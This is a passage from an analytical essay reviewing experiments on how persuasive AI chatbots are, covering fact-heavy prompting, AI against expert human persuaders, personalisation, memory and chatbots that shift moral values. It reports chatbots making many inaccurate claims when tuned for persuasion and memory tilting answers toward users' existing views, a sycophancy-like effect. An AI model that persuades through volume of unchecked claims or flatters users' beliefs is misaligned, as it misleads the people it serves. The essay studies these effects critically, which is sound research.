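The researchers tested instructions by giving the models one of eight prompts at random. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.34 pp. A prompt to supply plenty of facts and evidence produced 10.60 pp, or 27% more. Two prompts were less persuasive than the basic one: moral reframing, which presents a position as following from the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. Both look much like ways a chatbot might guide someone about values. But the researchers warn that these strategies could work better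 when people use them, perhaps because people find an AI less empathetic. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 pp.

The chatbots' claims were less accurate when the chatbots were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used one model to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and another, with access to web search, to rate each claim's accuracy. A sample of the results agreed fairly closely with the judgements of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August and March made it more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell by about 12.5 percentage points.

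When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make information up, it made more false claims than it did with the ordinary fact prompt, but it was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of the persuasion. The combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers expected to persuade most had an average effect of 15.9 percentage points. With these combinations, the chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That comes to about seven false claims in a conversation of several minutes, and a user would need to check all 22 to find them. Rational persuasion requires reasons that the user can inspect, and few people could inspect that many before the next reply arrived.

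### AI against expert persuaders

For some years, AI and human persuaders were about equally good. An early meta-analysis found no average difference between them, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues still found that an older model did no better than campaign material. Newer models are clearly more persuasive than humans, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

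In the first three experiments, the researchers matched each participant live with an AI or a human persuader and didn't say which. The persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something that wasn't political. The researchers recruited several kinds of human persuader:

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
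|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

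The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

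The fourth experiment tested whether people would act on what they heard. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand they talked either to an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's. The AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, though canvassers are used to talking to people rather than typing. Because participants gave away real money, it is hard to argue that they were only ticking the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the sum was small and they had only just been given it, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would set up a monthly direct debit.

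### Does AI win by the number of its claims?

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues propose that this difference explains the AI's lead. Because the AI writes faster, it can write longer replies, which contain more factual claims, and people's opinions move further when they read more claims.

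To test this, the researchers first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

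Then the researchers held the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and delayed each by about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimated difference was 0.0 pp, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The conversations had almost as many turns as before, so the AI hadn't simply lost people's attention. But the number of checkable claims per conversation had fallen from about 37 to about 12. The changes in participants' ratings also fit the explanation. They rated the slowed AI about 12 pp lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 pp lower on how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

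The third piece of evidence compares the average number of claims with the average effect for all 13 groups of persuaders, both human and AI, in the first two experiments. The number of claims alone accounted for 89% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89). When the researchers counted only accurate claims, R² fell to 0.75. Once they allowed for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI or a human made no clear difference. Participants also seemed bad at detecting errors, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with the feeling that the persuader had lied.

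The R² of 0.89 doesn't establish that making more claims causes more persuasion, because the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random. The groups with the most claims also wrote the longest replies and wrote them fastest, so anything else that increases with length and speed would show a similar correlation with persuasion. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, which is evidence against length alone as the explanation. But the researchers also suggest that long, instant replies may leave people little opportunity to think of objections. If that explains the effect, a chatbot that paused between replies could lose its advantage even if it made just as many claims.

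The experiment with the slowed AI was randomised, but it changed length and speed together. It therefore shows that the combination matters, but not which of the two is responsible or whether they work through the number of claims. The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only 13 groups, and because accurate claims are part of the total, so the two counts are bound to rise and fall together to some extent. These results don't justify concluding that people respond to false claims as readily as true ones, though nothing in the data suggests that people reliably resist false ones.

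Even if claims do cause persuasion, it isn't clear how. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to this person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. It is much more reasonable to be persuaded by a consideration one had overlooked, which teaches the hearer something, than by the length of the list.

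The best evidence against the explanation comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave newer models the fact-and-evidence prompt from the Levers study. Averaged over the models, it made no difference compared with a plain instruction to persuade. On immigration, attitudes shifted by 19.6 points with the fact prompt and 21.0 with the plain instruction, and on the minimum wage by 13.9 and 13.3. In a second experiment, in November 2025, the fact prompt seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had no association with attitude change. The strongest association was with suggesting an action, such as signing a petition. But the attitude change could easily have prompted the suggestion, because a chatbot has more reason to suggest a petition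 to someone it is already persuading.

Other explanations are possible. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and human persuaders tried to change people's minds about lifestyle choices such as going vegan. GPT-4 again wrote far more, eight sentences to the humans' two. But it also agreed with people more often, was more pleasant to talk to, and gave practical help, such as recommending particular vegan brands. A good recommendation might do more than another argument to persuade someone who already partly wants to give up meat.

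If the number of claims explained the whole effect, a long enough message would persuade as well as a conversation. The figures from the Levers study allow a rough check. Across its prompts, each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.30 pp, and the average conversation contained 5.6 claims. Even if the 200-word message had contained no claims, the difference would therefore explain only about 1.7 pp of conversation's advantage, which was around 3 pp. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may well have made more claims than the average model, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it leaves some room for the conversation itself to matter. A cleaner test would hold the length and speed of the replies constant, assign the number of claims at random, and add a group that reads the same claims in a single document.

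### Arguing back

People may also behave differently when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the view the participant had stated at the start. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

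Tomaino traces this to what people believe about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. People see little point in arguing with something they think they can't persuade. But when they don't argue, they don't rehearse their own reasons, which makes them easier to persuade.

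The belief that an AI can't be persuaded is not entirely right. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (Bozdag, 2026) reports that language models change their stated agreement with a claim when someone argues with them, and change it more over several turns. But an MIT Sloan article describes Boston Consulting Group consultants challenging a model's answer to a business problem, and the harder they pushed, the harder it defended the answer. In Tomaino's experiments, participants were right that the model couldn't be persuaded, whatever their reasons for believing so, because it had instructions to argue for the opposite side.

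Trust is a possible rival explanation. According to Stanford University (2025), Tormala and Lu found that people are more receptive to messages they disagree with when they believe an AI wrote them, because they think of AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That finding was about one-way messages, where people can't argue back. Both explanations could be true of conversations, and people who trust a source have less reason to argue with it.

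Tomaino's findings suggest another way to read the experiment with the slowed AI. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a machine, but a three-hundred-word reply in under a second is a strong hint. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 pp more human, so it may have lost some of its lead because they thought they were talking to a person and started to argue again. Nobody has tested this directly, and Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to tell whether this could explain much of the 4 pp gap.

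It matters for value guidance because the chance to object is the most obvious difference between a conversation and a lecture. If the daughter's brother told her that her marriage would survive having their father in the house, she would say he has no idea what her marriage is like. If her chatbot told her the same thing, she might read the paragraph and move on. She could object, but if she saw no point in it, the conversation would protect her little more than a leaflet would.

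### How far the results reach

The participants in the Levers study, the benchmark study and the expert comparison had signed up for paid online research. They didn't choose the subject or ask for advice, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. The experiments therefore show what an operator could do with a chatbot, but they are a poor guide to what a chatbot does when nobody has told it to take a side.

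Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long political discussions with an AI unless someone paid them, which is a good reason not to expect these effects across a whole electorate. This applies less to personal guidance. A woman who can't sleep because she is worried about her father may talk to a chatbot for an hour unpaid, and she will probably read its replies more carefully than a survey worker would. She also knows far more about her own situation than most participants knew about British policy, and in the expert comparison, the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

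All these conversations were in writing, where an AI's speed gives it the greatest advantage. In speech, a person can talk roughly as fast as a listener can follow, so the AI would lose much of that advantage. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. The daughter's brother, or a friend who has nursed a parent, has a standing with her that the debating champions didn't have with survey participants. None of these experiments shows that an AI would persuade her more than her brother or that friend would.

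Most of the evidence also concerns policy, and even within politics the effects vary. The Spokesman-Review reports on experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. About one voter in ten in Canada and Poland said the conversation had moved them to support the chatbot's candidate, but only one in 25 did in the United States. Many policy questions turn partly on facts that people don't know, such as what a measure would cost or whether it has worked elsewhere, and a chatbot that can make 37 claims in 15 minutes is well suited to such questions. It could make as many claims about falls, care costs and nursing-home staffing, and the daughter might change her mind about what would be best for her father without changing her view of what children owe their parents.

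## How much does personalisation add?

A chatbot that can make more than 20 factual claims in one conversation might be even more persuasive if it chose those claims to suit the reader. Personalisation means fitting a message to what the speaker knows about the hearer. Advertisers and political campaigns have long done it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, point out that profiling people and writing a separate message for each of them used to be too expensive to do on a large scale. Language models make it cheap to write those separate messages.

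Personalisation covers three practices. An operator can give the chatbot a profile of the user that includes facts such as age, education and political party. The chatbot can match its reasons to the user's moral outlook, for example by appealing to loyalty with someone who values it. It can also adapt during the conversation, using what the user has just written or what the system has stored from earlier conversations. A chatbot could combine all three, but most experiments test only one, and a result about profiles is weak evidence about the effects of memory.

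### Profiles

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on profiles. In it, 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4. Everyone first filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Some opponents, both human and AI, could see the other side's answers, and GPT-4 was instructed to tailor its arguments to them. The debates lasted about ten minutes and consisted of an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Topics ranged from whether the US should keep the penny to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

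The figure people usually quote from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is 64.4%, which is how often GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human debater, excluding ties. It restates an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and people who faced GPT-4 with a profile had 81.2% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than people who faced a human. Odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a chance of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%.

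So the 64.4% combines the advantage of GPT-4 over a person with the advantage of having a profile. In the 2024 working paper, which covers the first 820 participants, GPT-4 with a profile raised the odds by 81.7% compared with human debaters. Without a profile, it raised them by 21.3%, which converts to a win rate of about 55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so the fact that only one is statistically significant doesn't show that the profile made the difference. To isolate the profile's effect, we need to compare GPT-4 with the profile to GPT-4 without it. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives about 1.5, so the profile raised the odds by roughly 50%, equivalent to winning 60% of the time against the same model without it. With only 150 debates in each group, the margin of error is wide, and a rough calculation from the reported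 figures gives a range from no difference to more than double the odds.

Human debaters who saw the same survey answers showed no clear benefit. It is also unclear how GPT-4 used them. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* quotes Salvi as saying that the team found no linguistic "fingerprints" of personalisation. The team had looked for them with a text-analysis tool that scores writing for traits such as analytical thinking and emotional tone. GPT-4 wrote more formally than the humans whether or not it had the survey answers. If the answers did help, they may have changed which arguments GPT-4 chose rather than how it phrased them.

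The Levers study gives a much smaller and much more precise estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots that had information about the hearer with chatbots that didn't, which is the comparison we want. They tried three methods:

- They put the participant's starting attitude, and a written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party.
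- They trained the reward model, which picks the most promising reply, on all of the same information.

The average gain from personalisation was 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. Personalisation therefore had an effect, but a smaller one than a tenfold increase in computing and a much smaller one than an instruction to use facts.

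The two studies' results differ even when converted to the same units. On a standard conversion, a 50% increase in the odds is about 0.2 SD. If the SD in the Levers study was around 30 points, its 0.43-point effect would be about 0.014 SD, less than a tenth as much. Both studies could still be right if the true effect in the debates was near the bottom of its wide estimated range.

Other evidence is closer to the Levers result. The working paper by Salvi and colleagues describes an earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, who both later worked on the Levers study. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages, tailoring some by including people's demographic and political details in its instructions. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the rest. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major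 theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports two more experiments, with nearly 3,700 US adults, in which neither customised messages nor interactive chats did better than one well-written generic argument.

A profile may add little because it is a poor predictor of what will persuade someone. A chatbot given the daughter's profile (52, married, a Democrat) couldn't infer whether she is more worried about her father's safety or about her promise to him. And a good argument about hospital waiting times probably works on retired and young people alike, so tailoring it would improve it little.

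### Matching the hearer's morals

Someone's moral outlook could be a better guide than her age, at least on moral questions. According to Moral Foundations Theory, as summarised in *A Morality Based Target Audience Analysis and Quantum Open System Interaction Model*, people interpret social questions through five innate foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People differ in which of these they rely on most, so two people can judge the same facts differently.

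A chatbot steering the daughter toward a nursing home could make the same recommendation by appealing to any of several moral foundations. It could tell her that her father would be safer there (care), that it is wrong for her to do all the work while her brother does none (fairness), or that she could visit him as his daughter instead of being his exhausted nurse (loyalty).

An experiment in *Scientific Reports* tested this kind of matching by giving people the same chatbot recommendation in different moral language, according to the blog of Beppe Grillo, the Italian comedian and politician. Some read arguments close to their own moral values, and others read arguments that fitted their values less well. People with the closer match were more likely to accept the recommendation and more willing to pay for the recommended service. The effect was strongest among people with more definite political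 convictions. They also felt better understood by the system, and according to the blog this feeling made the recommendation more effective.

The blog gives no sample size or effect sizes, so we can't tell whether matching the hearer's morals did more than a profile did in the Levers study. The experiment may also overstate the benefit of matching, because it compared a good match with a poor one, and a poor match may put people off. Suppose a neutral recommendation would persuade 50 people in a hundred, a matched one 52, and a mismatched one 40. An experiment that compared only the last two would show a gap of 12 points, although matching had gained just two. A third group that read the recommendation without any moral language would show how much of the gap came from matching.

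The finding about feeling understood is also weaker than it sounds, because researchers can randomly assign which message people receive but not whether they feel understood. People who like a recommendation for other reasons may well say afterwards that the system understood them.

Earlier work found effects in the same direction. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages from ChatGPT that matched the reader's personality, political ideology or moral foundations were more persuasive than unmatched ones. In another experiment from the same period, researchers had ChatGPT rephrase political advertisements to suit readers' personalities, and the tailored versions did slightly better than generic ones.

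In the Levers study, however, a moral reframing prompt did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. The two results may not conflict. A chatbot that devotes its replies to the hearer's values has less room for facts, and facts seemed to be what persuaded people in that study. In the *Scientific Reports* experiment, the content stayed much the same while the moral language changed, so matching the hearer's values didn't crowd out facts. The outcomes also differed, since accepting a recommended service is not the same as changing one's mind about public-sector pay.

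In moral matching, somebody has already chosen the answer, and a person's values determine only which reasons she hears. Every sentence would seem to be about her, and the exchange can look like one of the more respectful kinds of value guidance, in which a chatbot reaches its answer by applying the values she already has. If she puts promises first, a chatbot giving that kind of guidance may have to tell her to keep her father at home, even if its operator sells places in nursing homes.

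A single transcript may not show which of the two has happened, since both would contain plenty of talk about her values. A tester could find out by changing the values and checking whether the recommendation changes too. If the chatbot recommends the same nursing home to a user who puts promises first and a user who puts her marriage first, it probably isn't applying either user's values.

### Memory and manner

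Many people who ask a chatbot for guidance have been using it for months, and it may have stored some of what they told it. Experiments that send questions to a fresh copy of the model don't measure how this stored information affects the answers. To test its effect, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 ChatGPT users in five US states ask about the 2026 midterm elections from their own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the preliminary results.

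Each participant asked ChatGPT the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. They repeated each question because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user has changed. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer's slant from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) and were not told whether memory had been on. The researchers then checked whether the difference between an answer with memory and one without it was larger than the difference between two answers without memory.

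Personalisation had an effect of 0.12 SD, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The sources and tone were much the same with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

A tenth of a point is small, and the audit measured ChatGPT's answers, not the opinions of the people who read them. The direction of the shift is more interesting than its size. Memory moved the answers towards what users already believed, though nobody had told ChatGPT to persuade anyone, whereas in the persuasion experiments an operator uses information about the hearer to move her towards a position she doesn't hold. The shift in the audit looks related to sycophancy, and it should make people less likely to change their minds.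 If the daughter has spent months telling her chatbot that family comes first, it may list first the considerations that favour taking her father in. That is a guess from election questions, though, and memory could affect answers about care for a parent differently.

Memory may also affect how people receive advice, even when the advice itself is the same. A chatbot that remembers the father's last fall might seem more like a friend who has followed the whole story, so the daughter might trust it more. The Princeton audit can't test this, because participants were never asked whether an answer had influenced them. An experiment could test it by giving people identically worded advice with and without a reminder of something they had said weeks before.

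Hruschka and Appel (2026) studied the effect of a chatbot's manner within a single conversation. In two online experiments, 1,035 US adults chatted with an AI about politics. When the chatbot practised active listening, participants' feelings towards people on the other side improved more. Participants also showed more intellectual humility and were more willing to talk again to someone who disagreed with them, whether human or AI. This suggests that a responsive manner can leave people more open to other views, whereas indoctrination, on the outcome account, leaves them less open.

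Warmth alone may have less effect than one would expect. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people rated a chatbot that gave moral recommendations. People didn't credit a warmer chatbot with more moral emotion, or see a more competent one as more of a moral agent. Their ratings depended more on whether the chatbot's tone fitted the choice it recommended. The experiment measured what people thought of the chatbot, but they may follow advice even from a system they don't think much of.

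### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement about how much personalisation adds comes from the choice of comparison group. A personalised chatbot looks impressive compared with a human debater, fairly impressive compared with a chatbot whose arguments clash with the hearer's outlook, and only slightly better than the same chatbot making its best general case. An operator deciding whether to collect people's data should care about the last comparison, because the operator could make the general case without the data.

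The chatbots also had different amounts of information about each person, but more information went with a smaller gain. GPT-4 had six facts about each opponent in the debates, while some of the chatbots in the Levers study had nine facts plus the person's starting attitude and the reasons for it. All of them had far less information than months of stored conversation might reveal, so the Levers result doesn't rule out a larger effect from memory.

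The most likely explanation is that the chatbots differed in how much they could learn about participants without a profile. In the debates, a computer assigned the sides at random, so a participant might be defending a view she didn't hold. Her arguments were a poor guide to her beliefs, and GPT-4 may have learned something from the survey answers that it couldn't learn from the debate. In the Levers study, people gave their own views over about seven turns. A chatbot could read their objections and answer them, so a profile had less to add.

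The topics may have mattered too. Salvi and colleagues excluded questions that call for research or technical knowledge and chose ones that anyone could argue from either side. Such questions depend less on facts, which may leave more room to choose reasons that suit the listener. Value guidance involves similar questions, such as what a daughter owes her father, so tailoring could have a larger effect there than the small gain in the Levers study suggests.

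If ordinary conversation already adapts to the hearer, 0.43 points is only the gain from extra information, not the whole effect of adapting. Adaptation could also explain some of the roughly 3 points by which conversations beat fixed messages in the Levers study. To measure this, researchers could have some participants talk to a chatbot and show others the chatbot's side of a stranger's conversation on the same issue. Both groups would read replies of the same length with the same number of claims, but only the first would read replies to what they had said. The second group couldn't answer back, so a third group would need to chat with a bot that works through a fixed list of arguments whatever they write.

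## Can a chatbot change moral values as well as opinions?

Someone who supports a tax because she thinks it raises a lot of money may change her mind when she learns that it raises very little. But no fact about nursing homes contradicts a daughter's belief that children should look after their parents. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying factual claims, as the experiments on British policy suggest, values should be harder for them to change than policy opinions.

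There are other reasons to expect resistance. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that moral principles are central to people's outlook on life, and that people often suspect anyone who tries to change those principles of a hidden motive. Many also think moral judgement requires feelings, which they don't believe machines have. But people who assume a machine has no agenda may be less defensive with a chatbot than with a preacher.

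Someone who firmly believes that killing is wrong and that saving lives matters may still have no settled view about killing one person to save five. Hard moral choices like this are unpleasant to make, so they may be glad to have somebody else decide. It could therefore be easy for a chatbot to change a person's verdict on a particular case but hard for it to change the values behind that verdict. The experiments on moral advice have mostly measured verdicts.

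### Advice with and without reasons

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They then showed people one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can push a large stranger into its path. The advice influenced people's judgements in both versions, and did so almost equally whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor".

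*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) gives the earlier percentages for the bridge dilemma. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger, 63% of participants thought it right, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. The figures for the moral advisor were 72% and 17%.

These gaps are very large, but they probably overstate the effect. The researchers analysed only people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In the 2023 experiment, that was 767 of 1,851 people. Those who ignored the advice might well have misremembered it as agreeing with their own judgement, and the researchers would then have excluded them. This would leave a disproportionate number of people who had followed the advice.

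The 2025 paper reports a second experiment, from May 2023, which tested whether people were persuaded by ChatGPT's arguments or by its recommendation alone. The researchers used one answer in favour of pushing the stranger and one against, and showed half of the 1,269 participants they analysed only the recommendation. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 70% approved of pushing after reading a recommendation with reasons and 77% after reading one without. When ChatGPT advised against pushing, 27% approved of it after reading the reasons and 23% after reading only the recommendation. Neither difference was statistically significant.

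Krügel and colleagues conclude that people follow the advice because it lets them escape a painful choice. Following it would then be a poor example of rational persuasion, since people can't inspect reasons they never received. But people could easily have supplied the missing reasons themselves. It occurs to almost everyone who hears about the trolley problem that five lives are more than one, and a bare recommendation may have led people to give that thought more weight.

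A larger set of dilemmas produced a less dramatic result. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four studies comparing AI and human advice. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly students, considered nine dilemmas. Some received no advice. The rest read short recommendations with reasons, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. ChatGPT had written all of them, so the study compared two labels on the same text.

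Advice to follow a moral rule raised the odds of choosing the rule-based option by 75% when it was labelled as coming from an AI and by 78% when it was labelled as coming from a human. For a typical participant and dilemma, the probability rose from about 42% to 56%. Advice to choose the option with the best overall consequences had no detectable effect under either label. Wolff suggests that giving reasons for such advice may draw attention to the harm it recommends. But in the bridge experiment, people accepted a reasoned case for pushing a stranger to his death about as readily as a bare recommendation. The mix of dilemmas may matter more, because two of the eight that Wolff analysed were non-moral choices, one of them between a train and a bus, and it is hard to say what following a moral rule would mean in those cases.

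Wolff's second study used everyday conflicts between helping others and suiting oneself, which are closer to the daughter's problem. Both altruistic and selfish advice influenced the 754 participants, though they followed altruistic advice more often. In the fourth study, people made a decision, read the advice and then decided again. They changed their decisions considerably more often when the advice opposed their first choice, so advice can change a judgement someone has already made as well as influence someone who is undecided. Again, it made no meaningful difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

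### Measuring rules and consequences separately

It is hard to tell from one changed verdict which value changed. A person who stops approving of pushing the stranger may have become more committed to the rule against killing, or may care less about the four extra lives. Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation to separate these possibilities. They credit it to the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski, who introduced the equations for moral dilemmas in 2013.

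Participants judge two kinds of dilemma. In the first, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so rules and consequences conflict. In the second, a similar act would do more harm than good, so it is wrong judged by either rules or consequences. For example, a doctor might break a patient's confidence to save several lives in the first and to spare a colleague some paperwork in the second.

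The method assumes that consequences settle a person's answer with probability U. When they don't, a rule against harm settles it with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

- When rules and consequences agree, the rate of rejecting harm is U + (1 − U) × D.
- When they conflict, the rate of rejecting harm is (1 − U) × D, because anyone who decides by consequences now accepts it.

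Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves U. Dividing the second rate by (1 − U) gives D.

Suppose someone rejects harm in 90% of dilemmas where rules and consequences agree and 45% of dilemmas where they conflict. Her U is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, and her D is 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82. After talking to a chatbot, she still rejects harm in 90% of the first kind of dilemma, but in only 30% of the second. Her U is now 0.60, and her D is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Process dissociation shows that she mostly gives more weight to consequences, but a study that used only conflicting dilemmas might report that she had become much less attached to rules.

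Lyu and colleagues removed five people across their two experiments for giving only consequence-based answers. Such a person has a U of 1, so calculating their D would mean dividing by zero.

D is harder to interpret than U. D rises while U stays the same only if a person rejects harm more often in both kinds of dilemma. If her rates go from 0.80 and 0.40 to 0.90 and 0.50, U stays at 0.40 and D rises from 0.67 to 0.83. A stronger commitment to moral rules would produce this change, but so would a general reluctance to approve of anything.

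### A chatbot for rules and a chatbot for consequences

Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some moral rules hold whatever the results, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more on their own.

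The participants had 6,106 exchanges with the chatbots, or about 49 each. That is far more contact than reading one transcript, though it comes to only two or three exchanges per dilemma. The researchers standardised the scores, so an average can be negative:

| Chatbot and score | Before | During the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules chatbot: D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules chatbot: U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
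| Consequences chatbot: D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences chatbot: U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principle and left the other roughly unchanged. This pattern is more informative than a change in one verdict, because finding a chatbot agreeable would give people no reason to shift so selectively unless they also followed its arguments or recommendations.

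Two weeks later, the effects were smaller but still clear. The difference in D between the groups fell from a Cohen's d of 0.90 to 0.53, and the difference in U fell from 0.98 to 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which is fair for the consequences chatbot, but the gap in D, or attachment to rules, shrank by about two-fifths.

They also conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered their earlier answers in the final test. They could have forgotten some answers after two weeks, but a person who has spent several minutes discussing whether to kill somebody may well remember her conclusion. A lasting shift would be much better evidence that participants had taken up a principle if the final test had used 20 new dilemmas.

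This experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Comparing the two chatbot groups removes any shared effect of practice, but it can't show how much people would have changed on their own. The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rules chatbot scored 0.77 SD higher on D and 0.75 SD lower on U. People who talked to the consequences chatbot scored 0.67 SD higher on U, with no clear difference in D. The first experiment's main result therefore also appeared in comparison with a control group, although the rules chatbot now also seemed to make people care less about consequences. Participants gave these answers straight after discussing each dilemma, with no later follow-up.

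### From dilemmas to policies

After the dilemmas, participants in the second experiment rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the rules chatbot raised people's D scores, which in turn reduced their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The consequences chatbot had no such effect on any policy, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what the consequences would be.

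The evidence that a conversation about imaginary dilemmas can change how people vote on abortion is indirect. It comes from mediation analysis, which multiplies how much the chatbot raised D by how much lower people rated a policy for each additional unit of D. For abortion, the chatbot raised D by 0.63, and the product, called the indirect effect, was −0.52 on a seven-point scale. This implies that people who scored one unit higher on D rated the policy about 0.8 points lower, other things being equal.

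The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but couldn't assign people's D scores. Some participants may score high on D and oppose abortion because they are religious, and would have done both without a chatbot. The product of the two numbers could then be clearly negative even if nobody's view of abortion had changed. A better test is whether the rules group's average rating of the policy was lower than the control group's.

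It is also hard to think of a moral rule that counts against all the policies on the list, which included abortion rights, gun control and torture. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are more attached to rules become wary of doing harm themselves, and so prefer to leave existing policy alone. But every policy on the list was new, so someone who had become reluctant to approve of anything would also reject them all. Asking some participants about repealing existing laws would help to distinguish a preference for the status quo from a general reluctance to approve.

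### Five minutes about a ruler

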